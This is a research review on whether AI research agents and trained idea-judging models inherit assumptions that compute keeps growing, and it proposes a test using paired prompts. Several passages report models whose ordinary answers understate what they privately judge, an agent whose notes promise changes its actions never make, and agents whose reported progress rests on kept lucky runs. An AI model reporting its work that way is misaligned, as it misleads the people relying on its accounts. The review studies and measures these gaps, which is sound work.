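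Giving the model a set of papers instead of only a topic made the ideas from that set 6% to 18% more alike. Pooling ideas from different sets made them 10% to 18% more varied for four of the five selection methods and made little difference for the fifth. So an AI researcher can explore more widely by reading different papers than by asking for more ideas from the same ones.

Choosing papers by citations did no obvious harm in this study, and gave slightly higher average quality than the other methods. But all the papers were from January to July 2026, so even the most-cited ones had little time to collect citations. The study doesn't show what happens when an agent searches the whole literature and finds the classics of the past decade. The scores are also only indirect evidence of where an idea came from, because they measure how a paper changes the model's word choices.

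Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found that agents stay close to their starting papers even when told to be original. They analysed 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks in 12 scientific fields. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between lists. The AI ideas were on average 0.322 from the centre of their five starting papers, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

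This comparison somewhat favours the human papers, because the agents had to start from all five papers, whereas a human paper counted even if it cited only one of them in passing. Average distances also varied widely between frameworks, from 0.265 to 0.382. If compute stopped growing and the best remaining ideas were ones that researchers had abandoned years ago, staying close to the literature would be a handicap.

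### When open questions sound settled

If compute stopped growing, many old questions would reopen. Researchers might ask, for example, whether a method they once rejected would help when runs stay the same size. The literature would contain closely related work, but it would usually have been done at other scales or on the assumption that compute would grow. An AI researcher would have to recognise that the question was still open despite this work.

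Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested whether models can recognise open questions and whether they say so. Zyskind took 40 questions from recently accepted papers that appeared after the models were trained, and hid those papers from the models' searches. For each question, the model answered an ordinary request to check whether anyone had studied it. In a separate session, the model had to answer yes or no using the same retrieved papers.

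| Model | Judged unstudied when forced to choose | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

The models usually identified the question as open, but their ordinary answers described related work as having answered most of it. They were much clearer about questions that had already been answered. When they had the relevant paper, they reported this in 88% to 100% of cases. Across 22 models that read identical papers, those with higher scores on a general capability index judged the questions more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their ordinary answers (a correlation of 0.81).

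Closely related papers caused much of the hedging. In a test on questions adapted from published studies, Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The drop was 47 percentage points when the model didn't remember the replaced paper from its training, but only 14 when it did. Removing misleading papers from an agent's search results would therefore remove only part of their influence.

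To see what the hedging might do, Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and advise on whether to pursue each project. They recommended explaining what was new after 84% of unclear answers and 23% of clear ones, but suggested dropping the project only once in 240 answers. So the hedging probably makes a project look less original more often than it gets it dropped. That could still matter in a system that ranks thousands of ideas by novelty, because questions reopened by a plateau would tend to rank low.

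The problem is at least easy to reduce. When Zyskind built new answers from each model's yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers, GPT-6-Astra's share of clear answers rose from 8% to 95%. But AI models classified all the answers in the study, and the evidence that the questions were open comes mainly from peer review, which can miss earlier work.

### Inherited defaults and beliefs about compute

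These studies show that models inherit defaults, rely on a few papers and make open questions sound partly answered. None of them shows that models have inherited beliefs about compute. An agent may insist on an old Hanabi library because the library's name appeared often in its training data, and it may still reason correctly about a training budget.

A direct test would be to tell a system that compute will stay flat and check whether it still recommends methods that help only if compute grows, for instance with paired prompts. No published study appears to have done this. For now, the claim that AI researchers have absorbed the rules of thumb is inferred from how they learn other habits.

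### Why the same text might protect them

The literature also contains the arguments against the rules. Sutton's essay includes the exception for constant computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), a scaling paper, cites both Hooker's critique and the paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho on unreliable scaling laws. The literature also includes plenty of work on small budgets. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) draws on several such projects, including nanochat, and tests whether agents can combine known tools under fixed budgets without a person choosing each experiment.

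A system that knows its budget may be able to work out what to do, regardless of which advice is most common in its training text. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a feature that estimates which model sizes are feasible with limited compute or memory, but it doesn't report how accurate the estimates are.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* that language models understand the effects of training choices. In one experiment, they trained models with code changes that took effect only after the first 20% of a run. They showed two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, that first 20% and a description of each change. Both correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs of runs. Picking the run that was ahead at that point was right only 46% of the time. The early curves couldn't reveal the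 answer, so the two language models must have used knowledge about training.

Trehan and Chopra's agents did worse at judging whether a project fit a compute budget. Their pipeline wrongly recommended one of the failed projects as feasible within six hours on a single GPU, and the agents never addressed experts' warnings about how much compute it would need. This evidence comes from an older model and a single project, so it doesn't outweigh the newer result. The tasks also differ, since predicting which of two runs will end with a lower loss doesn't require estimating whether either fits the budget.

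An AI researcher that handles its current budget perfectly still needs to be told what its experiments are for. Suppose a laboratory gives it $10^{20}$ FLOP to compare two designs. The right choice may depend on whether the winner will be used in a run of $10^{25}$ or $10^{27}$ FLOP. If the instructions don't give the size of that run, the AI researcher has to guess, and its training text comes from years in which the next run was nearly always larger.

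A laboratory could tell the system the size of the planned run and give it the laboratory's records, including unpublished failures. Zhao and colleagues found that adding related runs to the prompt cut models' errors in forecasting loss curves by 39%. But no method they tested could reliably predict which runs would fail, so better records may not be enough to prevent expensive mistakes.

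## How the rules could be learned from citations and benchmark results

AI systems can propose far more research ideas than a laboratory can test. Some researchers therefore train language models as judges that compare ideas and pick the most promising ones before anyone runs an experiment. The judges learn from past results, such as which method scored higher on a benchmark or which paper got more citations. Those results come from years when compute was growing, so a judge could learn the rules of thumb from them even if nobody had written the rules down.

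### How to train a judge

Each training example contains two ideas and a label for the better one, often with a research goal as well. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers adjust the model so that it gives the correct label $y$ a higher probability. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid g, h_A, h_B)$$

where $g$ is the goal and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the descriptions of the two ideas. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out some reasoning, picks an idea and gets a reward if its choice matches the label. A common algorithm called GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that earn more than the group's average.

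Language models often favour whichever idea comes first. The three systems below therefore get each question twice, once with the ideas in each order, and an answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores about 25%, while one that picks the same idea in both orders but is right no more often than chance scores about 50%.

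### Three trained judges

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues, who are not the group that compared optimizers, collected pairs of ideas and their results from AI conference papers. Each pair had been compared in the same paper on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict the winner and gave it a search tool that summarises earlier papers. In every test pair, at least one idea was newer than GPT-4.1's training data.

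*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by benchmark score. It pairs methods from different papers and trains Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the pairs. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations instead. It pairs papers from the same subfield and period, and labels the one with clearly more citations as better. The model that judges the papers receives only their titles, abstracts and dates.

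| Judge | Training pairs | Method | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Other models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Si and colleagues | 6,000 | Supervised | 52% | 77% | o3: no better than chance |
| Mule and colleagues | 10,619 | Supervised | 20% | 77% | GPT-5: 61% |
| Tong and colleagues, 30-billion-parameter version | 720,341 | Reinforcement learning | 70% | 83% | GPT-5.4 Thinking: 82% |

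The tests differ, so the rows can't be compared with each other. Each judge also did worse on another test. On leaderboards outside language processing, none of the versions that Mule and colleagues trained got more than 49% right, though GPT-5 got only 46%. Tong and colleagues took 83% of their training pairs from physics, and on computer science papers their judge scored 83.5%, compared with 87.5% for GPT-5.4.

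Wen, Si and colleagues also compared their system with human researchers. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, the system was right 29 times, while a majority vote of five experts was right 22 times. On 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Those 33 pairs all concerned ways of prompting a model, so they provide little evidence about training methods.

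The same fine-tuning helped GPT-3.5 much less, raising its accuracy from 45% to 54%. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, and Wen, Si and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better partly because it knew more about recent AI research. If so, some of the judge's skill comes from knowledge of a particular period, which could go out of date.

### How labels hide the compute budget

Whether idea A beats idea B can depend on the compute $C$ that researchers used to compare them. If the judge's input leaves out $C$, the most it can learn is an average over past budgets:

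$$P(A \text{ wins} \mid g, h_A, h_B) = \sum_C P(C \mid g, h_A, h_B)\; P(A \text{ wins} \mid g, h_A, h_B, C)$$

The first factor in the sum is how often researchers tested such ideas at each budget. It reflects researchers' habits and hardware at the time, and it can change even if the ideas don't.

Wen, Si and colleagues paired ideas from the same paper, which avoided many differences in experimental settings. The label for which idea did better still holds only at the budget that the paper used. It can also reflect uneven tuning, because researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, as many did when they compared new optimizers with AdamW.

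When the methods come from different papers, one may win just because it used more compute. Mule and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions of the methods and told it to leave out the experimental setup. One of their pairs compares two ideas on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The first shrinks a large model and trains it further, and the second turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by adding small trainable modules. The mixture of experts won, but the descriptions don't give the size of either starting model, so nobody could tell from them whether the winner had the better method or the bigger model. Some descriptions do indicate scale, such as one that mentions 66 billion parameters and a collection of 180 billion tokens.

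Citation counts depend on how fast compute grows after a paper is published, as well as on how much is available at the time. A benchmark result shows which method was ahead when it was tested, but citations accumulate for years afterwards. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the largest runs four years after a paper appears use about 280 times as much. A method that overtakes its rivals only at that size can still collect citations, so its count partly reflects compute that arrived later. Matching papers by date ensures that both had the same compute growth after publication, but that growth can still affect which one is cited more. A judge trained on citations is therefore more likely than one trained on benchmark results to give bad advice if compute stops growing.

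Compute seems to have only a modest effect on citations. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that access to compute seems to help but doesn't guarantee impact, and that institutions with less compute also produce highly cited papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analysed 13,921 papers on language processing. Papers that used more GPUs tended to get more citations, but total GPU capability explained little of the variation in citations. However, both studies looked at the compute behind the original paper, not the compute of the people who later used its ideas. They would miss the effect of compute when a small experiment became famous because its method worked in huge runs.

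### Reasons that depend on the period

The judge's written reasoning sometimes mentions scale directly. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge compares Google's report on Gemini 2.5 with a paper on a tool for extracting information from documents. It picks the Gemini report, partly because papers announcing "large-scale models" attract citations and partly because of Google's brand. In another, it picks a report on scaling up reinforcement learning over a paper on formal verification because scaling is a popular topic.

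Both predictions were correct. But the reasons explain why a paper gets attention, whereas a laboratory with fixed compute needs to know which method will work in its next run. The written reasoning may also not have produced the answer. One model that Mule and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning stopped writing reasoning partway through training and kept earning about the same rewards.

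### Checks for recency, length and famous laboratories

All three groups checked whether their judges relied on superficial clues. Wen, Si and colleagues compared their judge's accuracy on pairs where the newer idea had won and pairs where the older one had, then did the same for longer and shorter descriptions. They also added the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the losing ideas. Accuracy changed little in these tests, though the judge slightly preferred longer descriptions. They then tested 289 other shortcuts that a language model suggested the judge might be using. For 34 of these, accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the shortcut didn't favour the winner. The researchers say they can't rule out that the judge relies on misleading clues.

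Mule and colleagues found a clearer bias towards newer ideas. Their most accurate judge was right in 85% of pairs where the newer idea had won and 70% where the older one had. Four of the five versions they trained significantly favoured newer ideas. One version's output sometimes justified its choice on the grounds that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Three of the four versions trained by reinforcement learning also favoured longer descriptions.

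Mule and colleagues defend the recency bias by arguing that newer methods tend to be better. In their training data, the newer idea won about three quarters of the pairs from different years. But newer leaderboard entries often use bigger models and more compute, so part of the bias may come from compute growth, and newer ideas might win less often if growth stopped. The direct effect on accuracy would be small. If newer ideas won half of these pairs instead of the 72% in the test set, and the judge stayed as accurate both on pairs the newer idea won and on pairs the older idea won, its overall accuracy on them would fall from about 81% to 77%. Pairs where the winner itself changed would cause a bigger drop.

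Tong and colleagues tested 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on both sets, so the judge must have learned more than which names and topics are popular. It can still use a famous name when one is available, as it did with Gemini.

None of these checks shows that a judge can handle a change in compute. They regroup the pairs or alter the descriptions, but the labels still come from research done while compute was growing. The same is true of the test on papers from 2025, where the citation judge scored 83%. A judge that always favours whatever wins at the usual compute budget could pass all of these tests.

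### Methods X and Y

Suppose researchers have published 100 comparisons between two methods, X and Y. X usually wins with a large budget and Y usually wins with a small one. The numbers are made up:

| Budget | Comparisons | X won | Y won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Small | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

A judge that doesn't receive the budget can't tell the two kinds of comparison apart. If it gives X a probability $p$ of winning, its average loss is

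$$-0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.8$. The judge therefore picks X every time and is right in 80% of cases, about as often as the three published systems. But that average combines 95% accuracy at large budgets with 20% at small ones. A university group that follows the judge's advice will usually choose the wrong method.

After supervised fine-tuning, the judge still shows some doubt, because it gives Y a 20% chance. Reinforcement learning removes that doubt. If the judge answers X with probability $q$ and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer, its expected reward is $0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$, which is highest when it always answers X. This may be one reason that the judges Mule and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning were sometimes badly overconfident or underconfident. At worst, their confidence differed from their accuracy by 31 to 55 percentage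 points, compared with 19 for the supervised judge.

A compute plateau wouldn't necessarily make X the wrong choice, because X would still win in large runs. The judge's advice to choose X is wrong if X wins only in runs larger than any a laboratory will do. Citations can cause this mistake, because researchers may keep citing X for its results in later, larger runs.

### Adding the budget

If each example includes the budget, the rule learned from the same 100 comparisons becomes "pick X when the budget is large and Y when it is small." Accuracy rises from 80% to 92% overall, and from 20% to 80% at small budgets.

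If the budget is a number, a judge can also estimate where the winner changes. Suppose the small comparisons used $10^{19}$ FLOP and the large ones $10^{22}$. A simple model for the probability $p$ that X wins is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u + v\log_{10} C$$

Fitting the formula to the win rates of 20% and 95% gives $v \approx 1.44$ and $u \approx -28.8$. The two methods are equally likely to win at about $10^{20}$ FLOP, where the right-hand side is zero. We can't tell from only two budgets whether the formula is right, and 20 small comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty. But a judge that learned this could at least give different advice to a university group and a frontier laboratory.

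Some evidence suggests that judges can use such information. Mule and colleagues used examples that name the benchmark, and their judge correctly predicted that one method for classifying sounds would do better than another on one audio benchmark and worse on a second. A judge might likewise learn that which method is better depends on the budget, if its training examples stated the budget.

Getting each paper's compute budget would be difficult. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that more papers now state which GPUs they used, but many still don't. Calculating a budget also requires both the number of GPUs and the training time. Large budgets are mostly recent, so a judge could confuse the effect of compute with that of other improvements made in the same years.

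A judge also can't infer from the budget whether compute will keep growing. Budgets vary widely between papers, so a judge can learn from the differences. But frontier compute grew throughout the period that these datasets mostly cover, so they contain almost no examples of what happens when it stops. Adding the growth rate to each example would teach the judge little, because the rate hardly varies. Some groups have had flat budgets for years, and their results could help, but those groups could still adopt methods and models from larger laboratories. The practical solution is for the judge to predict which method wins at a given budget, and for the laboratory to supply the budget of its planned run.

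### When most comparisons are small

The judge could also learn the opposite preference, because academic researchers often test methods on small models with a fixed budget. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that a small share of papers accounts for much of the reported GPU capability.

Suppose methods X and Y have the same win rates as before, but 80 of the 100 comparisons use small compute budgets and 20 use large ones. X now wins 16 of the small comparisons and 19 of the large ones, 35 in total. The judge therefore learns to pick Y, even though Y loses 95% of the large comparisons. It would learn to pick X only if more than 40% of the published comparisons were large. So its choice depends on which experiments people could run, even when the methods stay the same.

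One of the real pairs, from a test of elementary science questions called OpenBookQA, suggests how a judge could learn to underrate scale. A method that combines a language model with a graph of facts beat a general model with 66 billion parameters that had seen only one example of the task. A judge trained on many such pairs might learn that specialised designs beat large general models, which is the opposite of Sutton's lesson.

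The shortcut tests by Wen, Si and colleagues provide slight evidence of a similar preference. One test picked out pairs in which the winning idea was tailored to particular data or tasks and the losing idea made existing models more efficient. The judge was right in 83% of these pairs and 65% of the others. This gap of almost 19 points is larger than the average of 13 for all 289 tests. But the gap was only 9 points for ideas that avoid extensive training, which is weak support for a general bias towards low-compute methods.

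The direction of the bias probably depends on which label is used. Comparisons within academic papers seem more likely to favour tricks that work at small scale, while citations seem more likely to favour methods that benefited from growth in compute. Nobody has measured either effect directly.

Even if compute stopped growing, frontier runs would still be far larger than most academic experiments, so some tricks that work at small scale would fail in them. A preference for small-scale tricks could therefore mislead researchers, even though it might look like good judgment.

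### From the judge to the idea generator

Tong and colleagues also used a smaller version of their judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model writes eight ideas in response to a paper, and the judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

Suppose four of the eight ideas resemble X, the other four resemble Y, and the judge always prefers X. Each X-like idea beats all four Y-like ideas and, on average, half of the other three X-like ones. The average reward is therefore 0.79 for X-like ideas and 0.21 for Y-like ideas. Training makes X-like ideas more common, and the idea generator learns the preference without being given a rule about compute.

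The training changed what the model proposed. Three other language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter version's ideas to the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases. When an untrained judge supplied the rewards during training, the figure was 73%. But the three models were also predicting citations, and nobody ran experiments to test whether the ideas worked.

Mistakes in such a system could be hard to notice. If a laboratory tests only the ideas the judge rates highly, it gets few results that could show the judge was wrong about the others. Retraining the judge on those results would tend to reinforce its ratings. The laboratory could avoid this by also testing a random sample of the rejected ideas at the budget it plans to use.

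## How to test an AI researcher for outdated compute assumptions

An AI researcher that had picked up the rules of thumb would give good advice while compute kept growing, so its ordinary work wouldn't reveal the problem. A laboratory could detect the problem earlier by asking it the same question twice, once assuming compute keeps growing and once assuming it stays flat, and checking whether its answer changes when it should. The five steps below are a proposed test, and researchers have already used most of its methods for other purposes.

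### Step 1: Build an answer key from measurements

A question belongs in the answer key only if researchers have trained models on both sides of a crossing point and found that a different option worked better on each side. Otherwise the test would just compare the AI researcher's opinion with someone else's.

Small models alone can't settle which option wins in a large one, as a formula from Wang and Kanamori makes clear. Suppose option $b$ beats option $a$ in a small model, with a loss that is lower by $m$. Let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ be the changes in each option's loss between the small model and a large one. In the large model, option $a$ is then ahead by

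$$G = \delta_b - \delta_a - m$$

More runs of the small model give a better estimate of $m$, but measuring $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ takes runs of the large one.

The table lists some candidates for the key.

| Choice | Better in smaller models or runs | Better in larger ones | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over a small maths and science collection | 16 | 8 | Measured at 50, 80 and 520 million parameters |
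| Passes over a small Wikipedia-derived collection | 36 | 24 | Measured at 35 and 80 million parameters |
| Web text from a pool of 670 million tokens | Filtered | Unfiltered | Measured; the order changes by about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP |
| Post-training on school mathematics | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Measured at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but with weaknesses |
| Web text from all of Common Crawl | Filtered | Unfiltered | Projected to change near $10^{30}$ FLOP |

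The first row is the best supported, because Wang and Kanamori confirmed their result at 520 million parameters in a second, independent experiment. The last row does not belong in the key, because Mohri and colleagues extrapolated its crossing point from much smaller pools.

The post-training row needs a warning because Li trained each of the largest models only once, and only with LoRA. The row uses DPO instead of SimPO, whose lead at 7 billion parameters may come from answer formatting.

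Some reversals are unsuitable for the test because more than model size changed. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent designed an image classifier. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in a model with 5.8 million parameters and raised it by 0.77 points in one with 22 million. The effects of two other settings also reversed. But the larger model had to sort images into 100 classes instead of 10, so it's unclear whether the model's size or the harder task caused the reversals.

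### Step 2: Write paired prompts

For example, the prompt in the first row of the table describes a laboratory that trains a model with 50 million parameters on a collection of 100 million tokens, mixed with ordinary web text. It asks whether the laboratory should plan for eight or sixteen passes over the collection when it trains its model in two years. The two versions of the prompt are identical except that in one, compute is growing and the model will be about ten times larger by then, while in the other, compute has stopped growing and the model will stay the same size. According to the key, the answer is eight passes if compute grows and sixteen if it doesn't.

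The correct answer in this example, sixteen passes, takes twice as much compute as eight. A system that always picks the lower-compute option when a prompt mentions flat compute will get it wrong. The answer key should include some questions where the correct option uses more compute and some where it uses less, so that this shortcut doesn't work.

Control pairs contain the same two statements about compute, but the answer to their question doesn't depend on those statements. The best control changes very little. Its question is how many passes to use for the 50-million-parameter model that the laboratory will train next week, and the answer is sixteen in both versions. Other controls can use choices where one option is better at every relevant scale, such as a Transformer over an LSTM.

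A third version of each prompt should leave out the compute outlook. This version has no right answer, because the size of the future model is unknown, but the reply shows what the system assumes by default. An assumption of growth is reasonable today but would become outdated once a plateau began, so a laboratory would want to know beforehand whether its system makes it.

A version of the test that includes the measured losses is also useful, because the system then only has to read off which option has the lowest loss at the planned size. If it succeeds with the losses and fails without them, it lacks knowledge of the methods, and better instructions about compute wouldn't help much.

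As with the trained judges, the laboratory should ask each question twice, once with the options in each order, and start a new session each time. Each pair then requires four prompts, or six if the laboratory also includes the version with no outlook.

### Step 3: Score correct changes against false ones

Suppose a laboratory has 120 sensitive pairs, whose answers should change, and 120 control pairs, whose answers shouldn't. The system changes its answer correctly on 48 sensitive pairs, or 40%, and changes it wrongly on 30 controls, or 25%. The difference is 15 percentage points. If $p_s$ and $p_c$ are the two shares and $n$ is the number of pairs in each group, the standard error of the difference is

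$$\sqrt{\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n}+\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.75}{120}} \approx 0.060$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. The system probably uses the outlook, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The 40% would be hard to interpret without the controls, because a system that changed its answer whenever a prompt mentioned compute would score well on the sensitive pairs but badly on the controls.

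The difference is also a fairly strict measure, because random guessing scores below zero on average. Suppose a system guesses at random on all four prompts, and a change counts only if its answers are the same in both orders. It would change its answer correctly on one sensitive pair in 16, but it would change its answer on one control in eight, because a control can change in either direction. Its expected score is therefore about −6 points.

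The sensitive pairs without a correct change deserve a closer look. They might break down like this, in made-up numbers:

| Result on a sensitive pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Changed correctly | 48 |
| Gave the answer for growing compute both times | 44 |
| Gave the answer for flat compute both times | 12 |
| Changed in the wrong direction | 4 |
| Answer depended on the order of the options | 12 |

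The system gave the same answer to both versions in 56 pairs, and in 44 of those it gave the growth answer. This imbalance is the sign of an outdated assumption, because a system that ignored the outlook and had no preference would have given the growth answer in about half of those pairs. The laboratory should also check whether the growth answers are simply the better-known methods, which would produce the same pattern.

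### Step 4: Compare words with actions

An AI researcher might pass the written test and still plan its experiments as if compute would grow. Safdar and Saadeldin saw a similar gap between what their agent wrote and what it did. When the agent stopped making progress, it repeatedly called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next experiment was another small change to the same design.

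A laboratory can test whether an agent's actions match what it says by giving it a fixed amount of compute for experiments and a decision to make about a future run. The laboratory tells one group of agents that the run will be much larger than anything they can test, and another group that it will be the same size as their largest tests. It then records which experiments the agents choose. Agents in the first group need tests at several sizes to see how the gains change with size, while agents in the second group should put more of the budget into full-size tests. The difference between the groups is the useful measure, because an agent may prefer small experiments however large it expects the future run to be.

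Several benchmarks already give agents research tasks with limited compute, although they don't vary what the agents are told about future runs.

#### Speedrun tasks

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the records of the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent starts from the code of one record and tries to match the next, with or without hints. Each attempt could run for at most an hour on eight H100 chips, and each agent got at most 20 hours in total. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

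$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old record took 200 seconds and the new one 180, an agent that reaches 190 seconds scores 0.5. Without hints, every agent averaged less than 0.2. The best agent, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, scored about 0.46 when it had pseudocode, a description and a short paper about the change. When it had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human records, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

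Those results are out of date. By April 2026, METR counted four official speedrun records that credited an AI agent alongside a person, though it rated none of the four ideas as deep. In May, two agents worked for about two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the better one reached 2,930. They did this with plentiful compute, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips.

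Prime Intellect's later *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* is more informative about how agents use their experiments. It compared 18 models on the same contest, without internet access, in 153 runs that each lasted up to eight days on eight H200 chips. The models started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result by then was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54%. These two stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared the models' best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal written output.

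Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, but they treated failures differently. Weaker models dropped a family of methods after one bad run, or took a bug in their own code as proof that an idea was wrong. The strongest models retried rejected ideas after the training recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a record by retuning an optimizer setting it had given up on, and Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped together even though each change did harm alone.

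These agents retested rejected ideas, which is encouraging because researchers would need to do the same if compute stopped growing. But the agents did so because the recipe had changed, at the same size and with the same chips. The result doesn't show that they would do it because the compute outlook had changed.

METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent, counting the cost of experiments. On the original speedrun, a 1% improvement takes people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500. Across six agent runs, the horizon ranged from $0 to about $3,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR attributes this partly to its setup, which gave the agents constant access to 32 chips.

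Two of the older models METR tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to improve steadily, but the gains vanished when METR repeated the final runs. An agent that records its best score so far will always appear to make some progress, because it keeps the lucky results. A lab running Step 4 should repeat the agents' final experiments before scoring them.

#### Research choices without the coding

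Poor coding can hide good research judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by having the model under test only describe experiments and interpret results, while a second agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each of the eight tasks allowed 40 hours on one H100 chip, and 24 human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that a model reached in 20 hours, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The doubling time was 14.6 months when measured by final score alone, without credit for using less compute.

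This is strong evidence that current models can do good research on a small, fixed budget, since an AI researcher that wasted compute out of habit could hardly have beaten the experts. However, the tasks have a clear score and give quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

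The models also had weaknesses that would matter if compute stopped growing. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, whereas the strongest human experts measured the random variation first and ignored any gain that fell within it. None of the models' 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a part that was new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions.

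The 40 hours don't include the compute that models use for thinking. In one comparison, making Opus 5.0 think more between experiments raised its compute efficiency by a factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. Total costs rose by 53%. In a total plateau, more thinking would leave fewer chips for experiments, so a test of plateau behaviour should count the compute used for both.

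#### Choosing which experiments to buy

The closest existing study to Step 4 is *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asks agents to predict the results of large runs from small ones. It has 30 prediction tasks, built from the results of past experiments. An agent sees a catalogue of experiments with their prices, usually in FLOP, and buys results in batches. It then submits a formula to predict the results of larger runs that are not for sale. Buying an experiment only reveals its recorded result, so the test involves no training.

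In a second setting, the agents are given all the results. The score in both settings is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as guessing the average of the hidden results every time.

| System | Median $R^2$, all results free | Median $R^2$, buying results | Median spending, share of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 18% |
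| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.73 | 0.54 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.51 | 35% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.74 | 0.35 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.26 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 18% |

The eight systems performed almost equally when they got all the results for free. When they had to choose which experiments to buy, all eight did worse, and the share of runs that failed outright (an $R^2$ of zero or less, or no score) rose from 11% to 32%. The loss came from their choice of experiments and not from buying in batches, because agents that bought the whole catalogue did about as well as those that got it for free.

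All eight systems preferred cheap experiments. Hy4-Preview typically bought 40% of the catalogue for 3% of the total cost. This can go wrong, as it did in a run where DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict how the error of 22 kinds of image model falls with more training data. The agent bought eight results for each of four cheap models to learn the shape of the curve, and two small-scale results for each of 14 others. It then assumed that all the curves fell at the same rate. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of −10.8, and the 14 models with two results each accounted for 96% of the prediction error. A few larger-scale results for those models would have tested the assumption.

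An agent that makes this mistake would also miss crossing points, because it would compare methods in small runs and guess how they compare in larger ones. Its choices still reveal little about its beliefs. The instructions set no spending limit, but the agents were told that their spending would appear next to their accuracy, which may have encouraged thrift.

This benchmark could serve as Step 4 if it had a hard budget and two versions of each task, one where the hidden runs are the same size as the largest ones for sale and one where they are much larger. If an agent buys the same experiments in both versions, it isn't taking the planned run into account.

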